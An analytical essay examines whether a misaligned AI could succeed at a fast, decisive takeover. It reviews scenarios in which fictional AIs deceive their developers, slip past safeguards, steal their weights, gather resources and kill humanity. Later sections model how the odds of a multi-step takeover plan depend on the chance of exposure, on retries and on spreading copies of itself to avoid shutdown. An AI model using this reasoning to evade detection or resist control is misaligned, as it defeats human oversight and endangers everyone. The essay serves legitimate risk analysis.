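# Whether a misaligned AI could succeed quickly and decisively in the real world

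## The fast takeover scenario and what critics dispute in it

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Since the mid-2000s, a small group of researchers and writers has argued that such an AI, once it became much more capable than people, could take control of the world and would most likely kill everyone in the process. In a takeover, one or more AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In the best-known accounts, the AI is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain, and the takeover is quick and permanent.

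*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay by José Luis Ricón on his blog Nintil, breaks the standard argument into three claims: people will build such systems, the systems will compete with people for resources, and the systems will win. Ricón found plenty of writing on the first two, but he complains that authors often assert the third without much detail. Someone who accepts the first two claims can still question the third, because an AI seeking control of the world would have to depend on laboratories, factories and power supplies, and overcome people who oppose it.

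### The scenario as told

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the debate much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His central term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out Bostrom's route to it as a series of propositions. An intelligent system has reason to raise its own intelligence whatever its goals are, since intelligence helps with nearly any goal. The speed at which it does so follows a simple relation:

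$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ ("optimization power") is the effort that goes into raising it, and $R$ ("recalcitrance") is how hard it is to raise. Suppose the system does part of the work itself, so that $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the contribution of human researchers. If $R$ stays constant, $I$ grows exponentially. This is the intelligence explosion, which gives the system the decisive lead. Benthall, who rejects the conclusion, points out that it depends heavily on $R$. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, because the easy improvements run out first, $I$ eventually grows roughly linearly rather than exponentially.

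Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the starkest version of this scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He claims that a sufficiently capable system with even moderate access to the outside world could easily become independent of human infrastructure. In his illustration, the AI gets onto the internet, orders materials from ordinary commercial suppliers, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to do the one step that requires physical work. This produces self-replicating microscopic machinery that spreads unnoticed and kills everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to find a plan at least as good. He therefore insists that people must get alignment (making an AI's goals match what its makers intend) right on the "first critical try",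 since nobody would be alive to try again.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, contains a longer story. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which gets smarter the more chips it runs on at once, and runs it on 200,000 of them for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics. The run comes to over a trillion units of thought, or about fourteen thousand years of human thinking if each unit is worth one English word, according to the numbers quoted in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the group AI in Context compares the story with its own video version. Scott Alexander summarises the rest of the plot in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the company's safeguards do not recognise, and arranges for its new aims to survive into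 the version that goes on sale. Copies of that version steal the model, rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency, and collect money and human helpers. Sable still needs people to keep the electricity on, so it puts off trying to wipe out humanity and starts a pandemic of a seemingly mild infection that causes cancer a month later. The world comes to depend on AI for treatments and gives Sable enormous computing power to develop them, and only then does Sable make itself superintelligent. By that time it has robots and factories, or something better, and no longer needs people.

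*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month forecast written as a story with two endings. In March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI that does the work of the best human programmers, and in December it has one that beats the best humans at every cognitive task. Between those dates, its researchers find evidence that a system called Agent-4 is lying to them. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor, Agent-5, makes itself indispensable to the company, the government and the military. Agent-5 then kills everyone with a biological weapon once the country has built enough robots.

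Critics tend to lump these together as stories in which every step works. That is fair to *AGI Ruin* and roughly fair to Sable. It is less fair to *AI 2027*, where people catch the AI and a single changed vote would have tied the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their other ending, in which humans remain in control, from that same vote. (Whether the race ending would then run as smoothly as they have it, in a world where other people also have capable AI, is a dispute of its own.)

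### Takeoff and takeover

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Writers call it fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or more. Rob Bensinger of MIRI describes a fast takeoff in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, where he writes that an AI that can do science and engineering would probably far outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)". This claim about capability leaves open who would control the world. Benthall points out that Bostrom needs an extra premise to get from capability to control, which is that a system whose intelligence grows exponentially will end up with a decisive strategic advantage. Benthall provisionally accepts this premise and disputes the exponential growth, but a critic could also dispute the premise itself.

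Takeoff and takeover can come in either order. In *AI 2027*, full superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman programmer, but the takeover is slower. Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, puts the AI's earliest move against humans at 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In the Sable scenario, people lose control well before the AI becomes vastly superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a third possibility, in a passage that Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Thousands of superhuman AIs might wait until they calculate that a change of strategy would succeed militarily. The takeoff before that point could have lasted decades.

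A takeover is decisive if the people who lose control cannot get it back, and a quick takeover need not be decisive. The simultaneous deaths in *AGI Ruin* would be both quick and decisive. If an AI seized a country's data centres and payment systems over a weekend, but engineers cut the power on Monday and restored everything from backups, the takeover would be quick but not decisive. A takeover could also be slow and reversible, for example if AI advisers steered a government toward their own goals for five years until an audit exposed them and the next government removed them.

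People most easily overlook a loss that is slow but final. Alexander mentions the chance that humanity fades gradually into the background, as kings and nobles did in the modern era, though this counts as a takeover only if it happens against human wishes. A commenter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, imagined a grandmaster playing chess against a machine at one move per year. The grandmaster watches the position worsen for decades, without any surprises, and still loses. *AI 2027* describes a partly similar situation. It names December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, and describes it as a time of incredible optimism.

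A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that its holder may never use. Another commenter in Grace's group gave the example of the United States in 1945, which had the first atomic bombs and might have dominated the world if it had had no scruples. A third replied that the Soviet Union had already lost a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42 and recovered, so the ruin of a few more cities might not have defeated it. Nobody can settle the question now, which shows how hard it is to judge whether an unused lead is decisive, even when the weapons and armies are known. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in the same thread that very fast gains in capability would tend to produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such gains, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

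### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

No one can say in advance what a superintelligence would do, but it may still be possible to predict that it would succeed. The best argument for this comes from chess. Someone playing a strong chess engine cannot predict its next move (if they could do so reliably, they would play as well as the engine), but they can predict with great confidence that they will lose. They need to know only the engine's goal and that it is better at achieving that goal than they are. Yudkowsky calls this combination of certainty about the result and ignorance of the means Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Ricón, who explains the idea with the Go program AlphaGo, adds that Vinge himself did not accept a variant of it.

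Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could fail to anticipate a superintelligence's moves because they don't know all the rules that determine what is possible. Transformer's *Book Review*, though otherwise critical, praises and quotes their explanation that a superintelligence would come with technology its victims did not know was possible, much as the Aztecs faced guns.

Ricón objects that if an AI "will always axiomatically find a way out", there is no point in studying how it might win, and he thinks this is why so few people have. He also thinks the analogy with unknown technology is weaker than it looks. A person from the tenth century could not have imagined air conditioning because they lacked the physics. People today roughly know the laws of physics and something about societies, and Ricón thinks it very unlikely that big exploitable regularities remain undiscovered in either.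 So people can foresee the outline of an AI's plan, even if the details would be alien to them. The AI would acquire resources and protect itself, at first by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet. Later it would need a way to give orders to humans or build robots. Its success would depend on its surroundings, and the same AI could do very little in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle or in seventeenth-century London. Ricón concludes that people can work on lowering the odds of an AI victory.

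His essay aims to show that an AI with no nanotechnology, no runaway self-improvement and no more than a skilled con artist's powers of persuasion would still pose plenty of risk. He objects to assuming, without argument, that a misaligned AI would win.

Part of his case seems weak. A chess player who knows every rule and can guess the engine's broad aims still loses, and knowing the laws of physics rules out some surprises but leaves many. But he is right that people's confidence in chess engines depends on a track record. That record consists of countless finished games, played on a board both sides see completely, with equal material at the start and no dice. In one 2014 example, cited in a comment in Grace's group, the engine Stockfish 5 beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who had an older engine helping him, by 3.5 to 0.5. No comparable record exists for a superintelligence against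 a civilisation. The inference from "much more capable" to "certain to win" therefore relies on evidence from a setting with unusually little luck and no way for the weaker side to add pieces.

People who tell takeover stories answer the charge of implausibility by saying that a story has to follow one concrete path, but the claim that the AI would win does not depend on that path. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the future could go many different ways which "all lead to the same place", provided a story like Sable's is allowed to begin. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their position to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they gave a specific route anyway because the exercise would have lost much of its value if they had only asserted that the AI would win. This reply is logically correct, because the chance that some route works is at least as high as the chance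 that any particular route does. A reader who finds a hole in the Sable plot has therefore refuted only that plot, not the claim that the AI would win.

But if the failure of one path is no evidence against the claim, a vivid path is not much evidence for it either, and the claim has to rest on the general argument from superior ability. The reply also doesn't answer objections that apply to every path. For example, any path to lasting control requires physical work and requires the AI to outlive the people who maintain its hardware. If that physical work takes years no matter who plans it, or if nobody can build new technology without trial and error, every path is slower.

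### A good plan can still fail

Much of the argument confuses the quality of a decision with its outcome, which decision theorists treat separately. Suppose an AI has three plans with chances of success of 90%, 70% and 40%. It picks the first, which is the right choice given everything it could know, but that plan will still fail one time in ten. Such a failure does not show that the AI reasoned badly, and better reasoning about the same three plans would not have prevented it. A more intelligent AI can find a fourth plan, or gather information to learn which plan will work this time. But its chance of success cannot exceed that of the best plan available, which depends on the world as much as on the AI.

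An AI might attempt a takeover even with poor odds, so an attempt alone would not show that it was likely to succeed. A commenter in Grace's group pointed out that the United States would probably have turned down a gamble with a 50% chance of global dominance and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk might take that gamble for an enormous prize, and one that expected to be shut down next week might accept much worse odds.

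The critics' claim has a modest form, that even a superintelligence with a well-chosen plan would face a real chance of failure, and a strong form, that it would fail more often than not. The modest form is easy to defend, but it does not imply the strong one, because a plan with a 90% chance of success is uncertain and still very likely to work. To defend the strong form, a critic has to show that even the best available plan would probably fail. Pointing out that the world is unpredictable does not show this without an estimate of how much that lowers the chance of success.

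The modest form of the objection matters more for high estimates of the risk than for low ones. Alexander reports that people at MIRI are cagey about their probability that AI wipes out humanity, but that it seems to be around 95–99%. That is too high to be consistent with a one-in-ten chance that the attempt fails, unless another attempt soon follows. His own estimate is under 25%. If he had reached 25% by assuming the AI would succeed, the same correction would lower it to 22.5%, which would change nothing he does. Even the strong form is less reassuring than it seems, since an attempt with a 30% chance of success would probably fail but would still be among the worst risks anyone has run.

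### What reviewers made of Sable

The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are the fullest recent argument over whether such a story is believable. Several of the unfavourable ones came from people who share the authors' worry about AI. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025, granted that some elements of the Sable chapters sound plausible. But she objected that fast takeoff plays a major role in the story, while the book gives the idea only two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it. Without a radical discontinuity, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail, because continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one chance. Transformer's reviewer also found that the book made too many assumptions without sufficient justification.

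Alexander, who recommends the book to general readers, criticized the story more than the argument. He called the technique that lets Sable grow smarter with more chips a *deus ex machina*. He wrote that it is not especially implausible, but it is an extra assumption, and it replaces a world where many competing AIs improve over years with one where a single AI becomes dangerous at a particular moment. Each later twist gives the reader another chance to stop believing the story. He preferred *AI 2027*, in which companies and governments hand over control for ordinary economic reasons. He acknowledges that he worked on it, so the comparison is not neutral.

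Yudkowsky and Soares gave their answer in the book's online resources, under the heading *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* They wrote that they had chosen "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios", and that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have let the story skip from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9. Harms, arguing against Collier, also said that Yudkowsky and Soares limited Sable's self-improvement on purpose, to show that the danger does not require an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and she printed his answer and disagreed. AI in Context's version of the story offers some outside support. It drops the special scaling technique, has Sable reason in text and run as many separate copies, and still ends in a takeover.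 This shows that the plot does not need the scaling technique, but it is not evidence that the plot would work in reality.

The answer at least partly meets Alexander's charge that the authors rigged the scenario, but it weakens the argument from chess. That argument is strongest when the gap in ability is enormous, and the authors deliberately made Sable's gap smaller. An AI that cannot yet improve itself very far has to slip past the safeguards, steal its own weights unnoticed, stay hidden for months and manage a pandemic without losing the people it depends on. It is reasonable to ask how likely each of these steps is, and "it would find a way" is a weaker reply for such an AI than for a full superintelligence.

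Harms and Collier also disagree about how many chances people get, and Harms's argument on this point has a gap. He agrees that slower progress would help people learn. But he says that a weaker AI's failed takeover does not give anyone experience with AIs strong enough to succeed, just as earlier space missions do not give anyone a second try at deflecting an asteroid. He defines the "it" of the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and so, once someone builds it, it will. Ricón's complaint about axioms applies to this step. AIs can be more or less capable of a takeover. One system might have a 5% chance of succeeding, a later one 30%, and a still later one 90%. If so, no single system is the first to pose an all-or-nothing test, and a system that could have won may try and fail.

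## How far ahead events can be predicted

The quality of an AI's best plan depends partly on how well it can predict the results of its actions. Some critics of the takeover scenario argue that physics limits such predictions, no matter how intelligent the AI is. Their argument comes from the study of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until prediction fails.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

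In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, calculates an upper limit on how far ahead events can be predicted in one simple case. Three round disks sit near the top of a pinball table. Each has radius $R$, and the gap between any two is at least $L$. Heninger leaves out friction, slope and bumpers, and asks how long a player could keep the ball bouncing among the disks.

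Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance $b$ from its centre. It hits the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. A second ball, whose aim differs by a tiny amount $db_0$, hits at an angle that differs by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it came in, so the two paths leave the disk in directions that differ by $2\,d\theta$. They then travel at least $L$ before reaching another disk, and by that time the distance between them is

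$$db_1 \;\geq\; 2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0$$

Heninger uses $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an error as wide as an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, has grown by a factor of at least $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it completely. Nobody can start with a much smaller error, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, however powerful its computers or precise its machinery.

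Better measurement helps only a little. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces. Each extra bounce requires five times the precision of the one before, so making the measurement a million times finer, down to the size of an atom, adds only $\ln(10^6)/\ln 5 \approx 8.6$ bounces. Heninger suggests that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might start to outpredict people after about eight bounces, which would give it an advantage of about four bounces.

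Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend the point to any system whose errors grow exponentially. Their main example is the weather, where they write that simulations more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Forecasts have improved roughly linearly over the decades, and they guess that this is because computer power has grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder. Machine learning has not yet changed this very much. ECMWF, the European weather centre, runs a forecasting competition for AI systems and reports that beating historical averages three to four weeks ahead "remains challenging".

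Heninger and Johnson also ask whether people are chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some conditions, but nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic noise enough to affect what a person does. If it does, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond to a message, and precise long-term manipulation would be harder. This would matter to an AI like Sable, which needs human helpers for years.

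An AI looking for helpers would rarely need to know what one particular person will do, so limits on prediction would hinder it less than they first appear to. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not. Forecasters can predict that London will be colder in March than in July, for example, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next March. Similarly, an AI that sends out ten thousand job offers needs only a rough idea of how many people will accept. The exceptions are systems whose statistics themselves shift unpredictably. A government in crisis may well be one, and a takeover attempt would probably cause such a crisis if anyone noticed it.

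### Do the returns to intelligence shrink over long horizons?

Politics and business have no equation like the one for pinball, but two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, made a looser version of the argument about them in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They call large human systems "chaotic" without claiming that they meet the formal definition. They argue that a sophisticated model predicts much better than a simple rule of thumb over short horizons. As the horizon lengthens, every forecast gets worse, until the sophisticated model does no better than the rule of thumb and extra intelligence gives no advantage. They say this happens in weather forecasting and seems to happen in economic forecasting.

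Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised the word "superforecaster" for people with exceptional forecasting records, advises forecasters to ignore questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions on which nobody beats chance. He tells them to work on the questions in between, in the "Goldilocks zone", where effort improves forecasts.

Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a larger advantage over people at short-term goals than at long-term ones. Designing a bridge, writing a program and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals in their sense, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Running a company for a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human one, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one. They assume for the sake of argument that an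 AI could make long-term plans, but they doubt that its plans would be much better than those of people, who would have AI engineers and advisers of their own.

The evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had cognitive scores about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. Doctors scored about 1.2 and economists about 1, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They think it implausible that firms that pay their executives so much are overlooking cleverer candidates.

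This is weak evidence even about people. Medical schools select on academic results, so the doctors' high scores may reflect admission requirements more than the demands of the work. Firms choose executives for experience, ambition and connections as well as intelligence, and selecting on several traits at once produces people who are only moderately above average on each. Suppose the executives of large firms were the top one in a thousand on some overall measure of suitability, which would put them about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on average. An average cognitive score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean would then imply a modest but positive correlation, about 0.25, between cognitive score and suitability. The correlation would have to be close to 1 for the executives to come from the top 0.1% of cognitive scores.

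In the same figures, however, executives of larger firms scored higher. Executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, those of firms with 25 to 249 about 0.6, and those of firms with 250 or more about 0.85. Barak and Edelman count the number of people involved as part of a decision's horizon, so by their definition executives' scores rise as the horizon grows.

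The Swedish data are very weak evidence about minds outside the human range, because all the men tested had human brains that worked at roughly the same speed. Similarly, someone who timed nineteenth-century messengers might have found that the fastest runners delivered few more letters than the average ones, but this would not have shown what the telegraph could do. A superintelligence might run as thousands of copies and read everything a government publishes, and nobody can extrapolate to it from differences of one standard deviation among Swedish men. Barak and Edelman's argument about horizons therefore can't rely on these data.

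A reader commenting on the essay also objected to where it draws the line, arguing that science depends on long-term programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and it was not at all obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many executives think mainly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

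Even if Barak and Edelman are right, their argument affects some takeover stories more than others. A plan that takes a week falls within the period where extra intelligence helps most. The simultaneous strike in *AGI Ruin* needs little long-range forecasting once the machinery for it exists. The argument is a bigger problem for Sable's plan, because Sable has to foresee how governments, companies and hospitals will respond to a pandemic over a much longer period.

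### Succeeding without foresight

One reply to the argument that chaos would defeat a superintelligence's long plans is that it would defeat human ones too, yet people have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox. The argument is that plans need predictions, that chaotic systems are common, and that nobody can predict them for long. Applying it to a superintelligence but not to people requires another premise, that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, so a better mind would find little more. This is very hard to show, and it fits badly with the expectation that human science will keep advancing for a long time.

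Heninger and Johnson write that a superintelligence could undoubtedly do far better than people at many tasks, and that chaos limits only some abilities. The dispute is about whether a takeover needs the abilities that chaos limits.

Pinball suggests that a planner can often do without long-range predictions. Heninger writes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so that it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. He adds that this makes for a pretty boring game, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. The professionals' consistent success undermines his broader conclusion that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. The limit of twelve bounces is correct, but good players mostly avoid the long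 series of bounces to which it applies.

Outside games, a planner can also choose plans that work in most of the futures it can imagine. Insurers make money without knowing which houses will burn down. Similarly, an AI could rent computing power from forty companies without having to predict which ten would close its account. It might prefer this to a cleverer plan that depended on a particular official making a particular decision in June.

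Some chaotic or unstable systems can also be controlled without predicting them far ahead. A rigid pendulum standing upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, with no measurement or calculation. Sensitivity to small differences can even help whoever is in control, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

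More often, a controller relies on feedback, repeatedly checking what has happened and correcting for it. Suppose that a player could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce, using a magnet under the table and a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow about fivefold, to half a millimetre, before the next correction reduced it again. The player could keep the ball bouncing among the disks indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead. Without the magnet, the player could use the same camera to predict about three bounces ahead.

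Together these replies defeat the claim that chaos alone would stop a superintelligence. It would still need some foresight, because feedback helps only if the AI can see the result of each move before the error grows too large and can then correct the error. An AI that is quietly building up money and computers could often do both, since it can open another account when a bank closes one. It could not easily correct a mistake that revealed its activities to its developers.

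Speed therefore involves a trade-off. An AI that strikes quickly only has to predict events a short way ahead, but it has little time to make corrections. An AI that accumulates power slowly can make thousands of corrections, but it has to cope with elections, wars and rival inventions that nobody foresaw, and someone might notice each correction. People can also deliberately make themselves harder to predict. If a company chooses the dates of its security inspections by rolling dice, no intruder, however intelligent, can predict them without seeing or influencing the dice.

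### What forecasting contests have measured

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They admitted being somewhat vague about how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

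Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, compares a team of AI forecasters with a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans were well ahead, and the AI team scored −20.03. In the spring 2026 tournament, the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. That comparison covered 99 questions that resolved within months, on subjects ranging from geopolitics to technology and business. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The humans still looked stronger individually, since nine of the ten Pros outscored every AI.

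ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its scores are based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater claimed in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that their system already matched superforecasters. By July 2026 the institute agreed that several systems had probably caught up, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

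Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often call for more judgement. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the second half, though the margin was not statistically convincing. The institute warned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, because its superforecasters last answered questions in 2024.

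Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, pressed this objection further in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the people in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. It also complained that questions such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo are nothing like the unfamiliar political problems its clients bring.

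Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found another problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives most entrants the market price, so an entrant can do fairly well by copying it. Of the 527 entries Dominus compared with the price, 442 did significantly worse than copying it would have. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, the best people and the best AI both add little to the public market price. The price may already be near the limit of what anyone can know, or they may just not have got very far past it yet.

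On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions covered politics, disease and prices over about four months, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres, and the price of Brent crude oil. The humans who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best in the world. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close.

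Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed so far, but these results offer it little support. AI has roughly matched the best forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and nobody has yet shown that it is meaningfully better. AI would reach the human level at some point whether it was about to stop there or go far past it. The speed of the change counts against the prediction, since the AI team closed nearly all of a twenty-point gap in about a year. If people are near the limit of how well events can be predicted, progress should slow sharply from here.

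### How much room is left

A 2015 result suggests that better judgement can extend foresight a long way. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found, as the Hindustan Times article recounts, that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is a fivefold difference among humans. Extending prediction fivefold in Heninger's pinball game, from two bounces to ten, would require a starting error about 390,000 times smaller, and it is hard to believe that the superforecasters' information was better by anything like that factor. World events over a year therefore seem to be much less chaotic than pinball, and Barak and Edelman's point of zero returns must lie further off than ordinary forecasters' performance would suggest.

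*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reviews the case that forecasting skill has a low ceiling. Daniel Reeves, who makes that case, co-authored a 2010 study that found prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sport and 6% on cinema takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes results unusually hard to predict. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly face geopolitical questions, improve on a basic guess by about three times as much as the sports markets did. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans.

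Alexander still expects the best possible AI forecaster to have only a modest advantage. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that this forecaster would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He bases these numbers on analogies, such as the lead chess engines have over human champions, and describes part of the calculation as napkin maths. They are the only numerical estimates in this dispute, and they imply that even an ideal forecaster would remain uncertain about much of the future.

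A small advantage in prediction is much more useful to someone who can use it many times. A trader with a 55% chance of winning each of a thousand independent, equal even-money bets will end up ahead more than 99% of the time, but has a 45% chance of losing any single bet. So an AI could become rich by forecasting slightly better than the market and still be unsure whether one decisive move against a government would work.

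The contests also leave out most of the forecasts that such an AI would need. Their questions are about events that the forecaster only observes, but a planner also has to answer what forecasters call conditional questions, about what will happen if it acts. For example, it may need to know whether anyone will notice if it copies its weights to a rented server. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

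Researchers have barely tested forecasts over many years, because they have to wait for the outcomes. Alexander knows of one study of forecasts made twenty-five years ahead, and all the forecasters in it were human.

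## How chance adds up over a plan of many steps

Each question in a forecasting contest concerns a single event, but a takeover like Sable's would depend on many. Critics sometimes argue that although each step would probably work, the whole plan probably would not, simply because it has so many steps. Whether this argument holds depends mostly on what happens when a step fails.

### Twenty steps

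Suppose a misaligned AI has a plan with twenty steps, all of which must succeed for the plan to work. If each step has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that the whole plan works is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the AI cut its failure rate at each step from 5% to 1%, that chance would rise to about 82%.

People can finish long projects because they notice most of their slips and redo the step. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 tries. At one failure in 200, someone would get through 200 trivial steps without a slip only 37% of the time, and people finish projects much longer than that.

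If the AI can retry each step once without penalty, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds 95% of the time. If the AI could retry without limit or penalty, errors would only delay its success.

But retries are rarely free in a plan that other people would want to stop. Let $p$ be the chance that a try works, and let $d$ be the chance that a failed try exposes the AI and ends the whole attempt. If the AI can otherwise try again as often as it likes, its chance $s$ of getting through the step is

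$$s = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

The $p$ on its own covers a first try that succeeds. The other term covers a first try that fails without ending the plan, after which the AI retries the same step. With $p$ at 95% and $d$ at 30%, the AI passes each step 98.4% of the time and completes the plan 73% of the time.

| Chance that a try works | After a failed try | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all twenty |
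|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | the attempt ends | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | the attempt ends | 99% | 82% |
| 95% | one free retry | 99.75% | 95% |
| 95% | unlimited retries, but 30% of failures end the attempt | 98.4% | 73% |
| 50% | unlimited retries, but 1% of failures end the attempt | 99.0% | 82% |

The AI in the last row fails half the time, yet it does as well as one that gets 99% of its tries right but can never repeat any. Exposure limits the plan more than error does. An AI that makes many errors but is never noticed will finish late, while a careful one under close watch will finish 36% of the time. When there is some exposure, the error and exposure rates multiply, so reducing either one helps. Halving the error rate in the 73% case raises the plan's chance of success to 86%, and halving the exposure raises it to 85%.

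Exposure does not always end an attempt. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives two examples in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. An AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world might be very hard to eradicate, even if everyone knows about it. So $d$ may fall as the plan proceeds. If $d$ is 30% for the first five steps and 5% for the other fifteen, the AI completes the plan 89% of the time.

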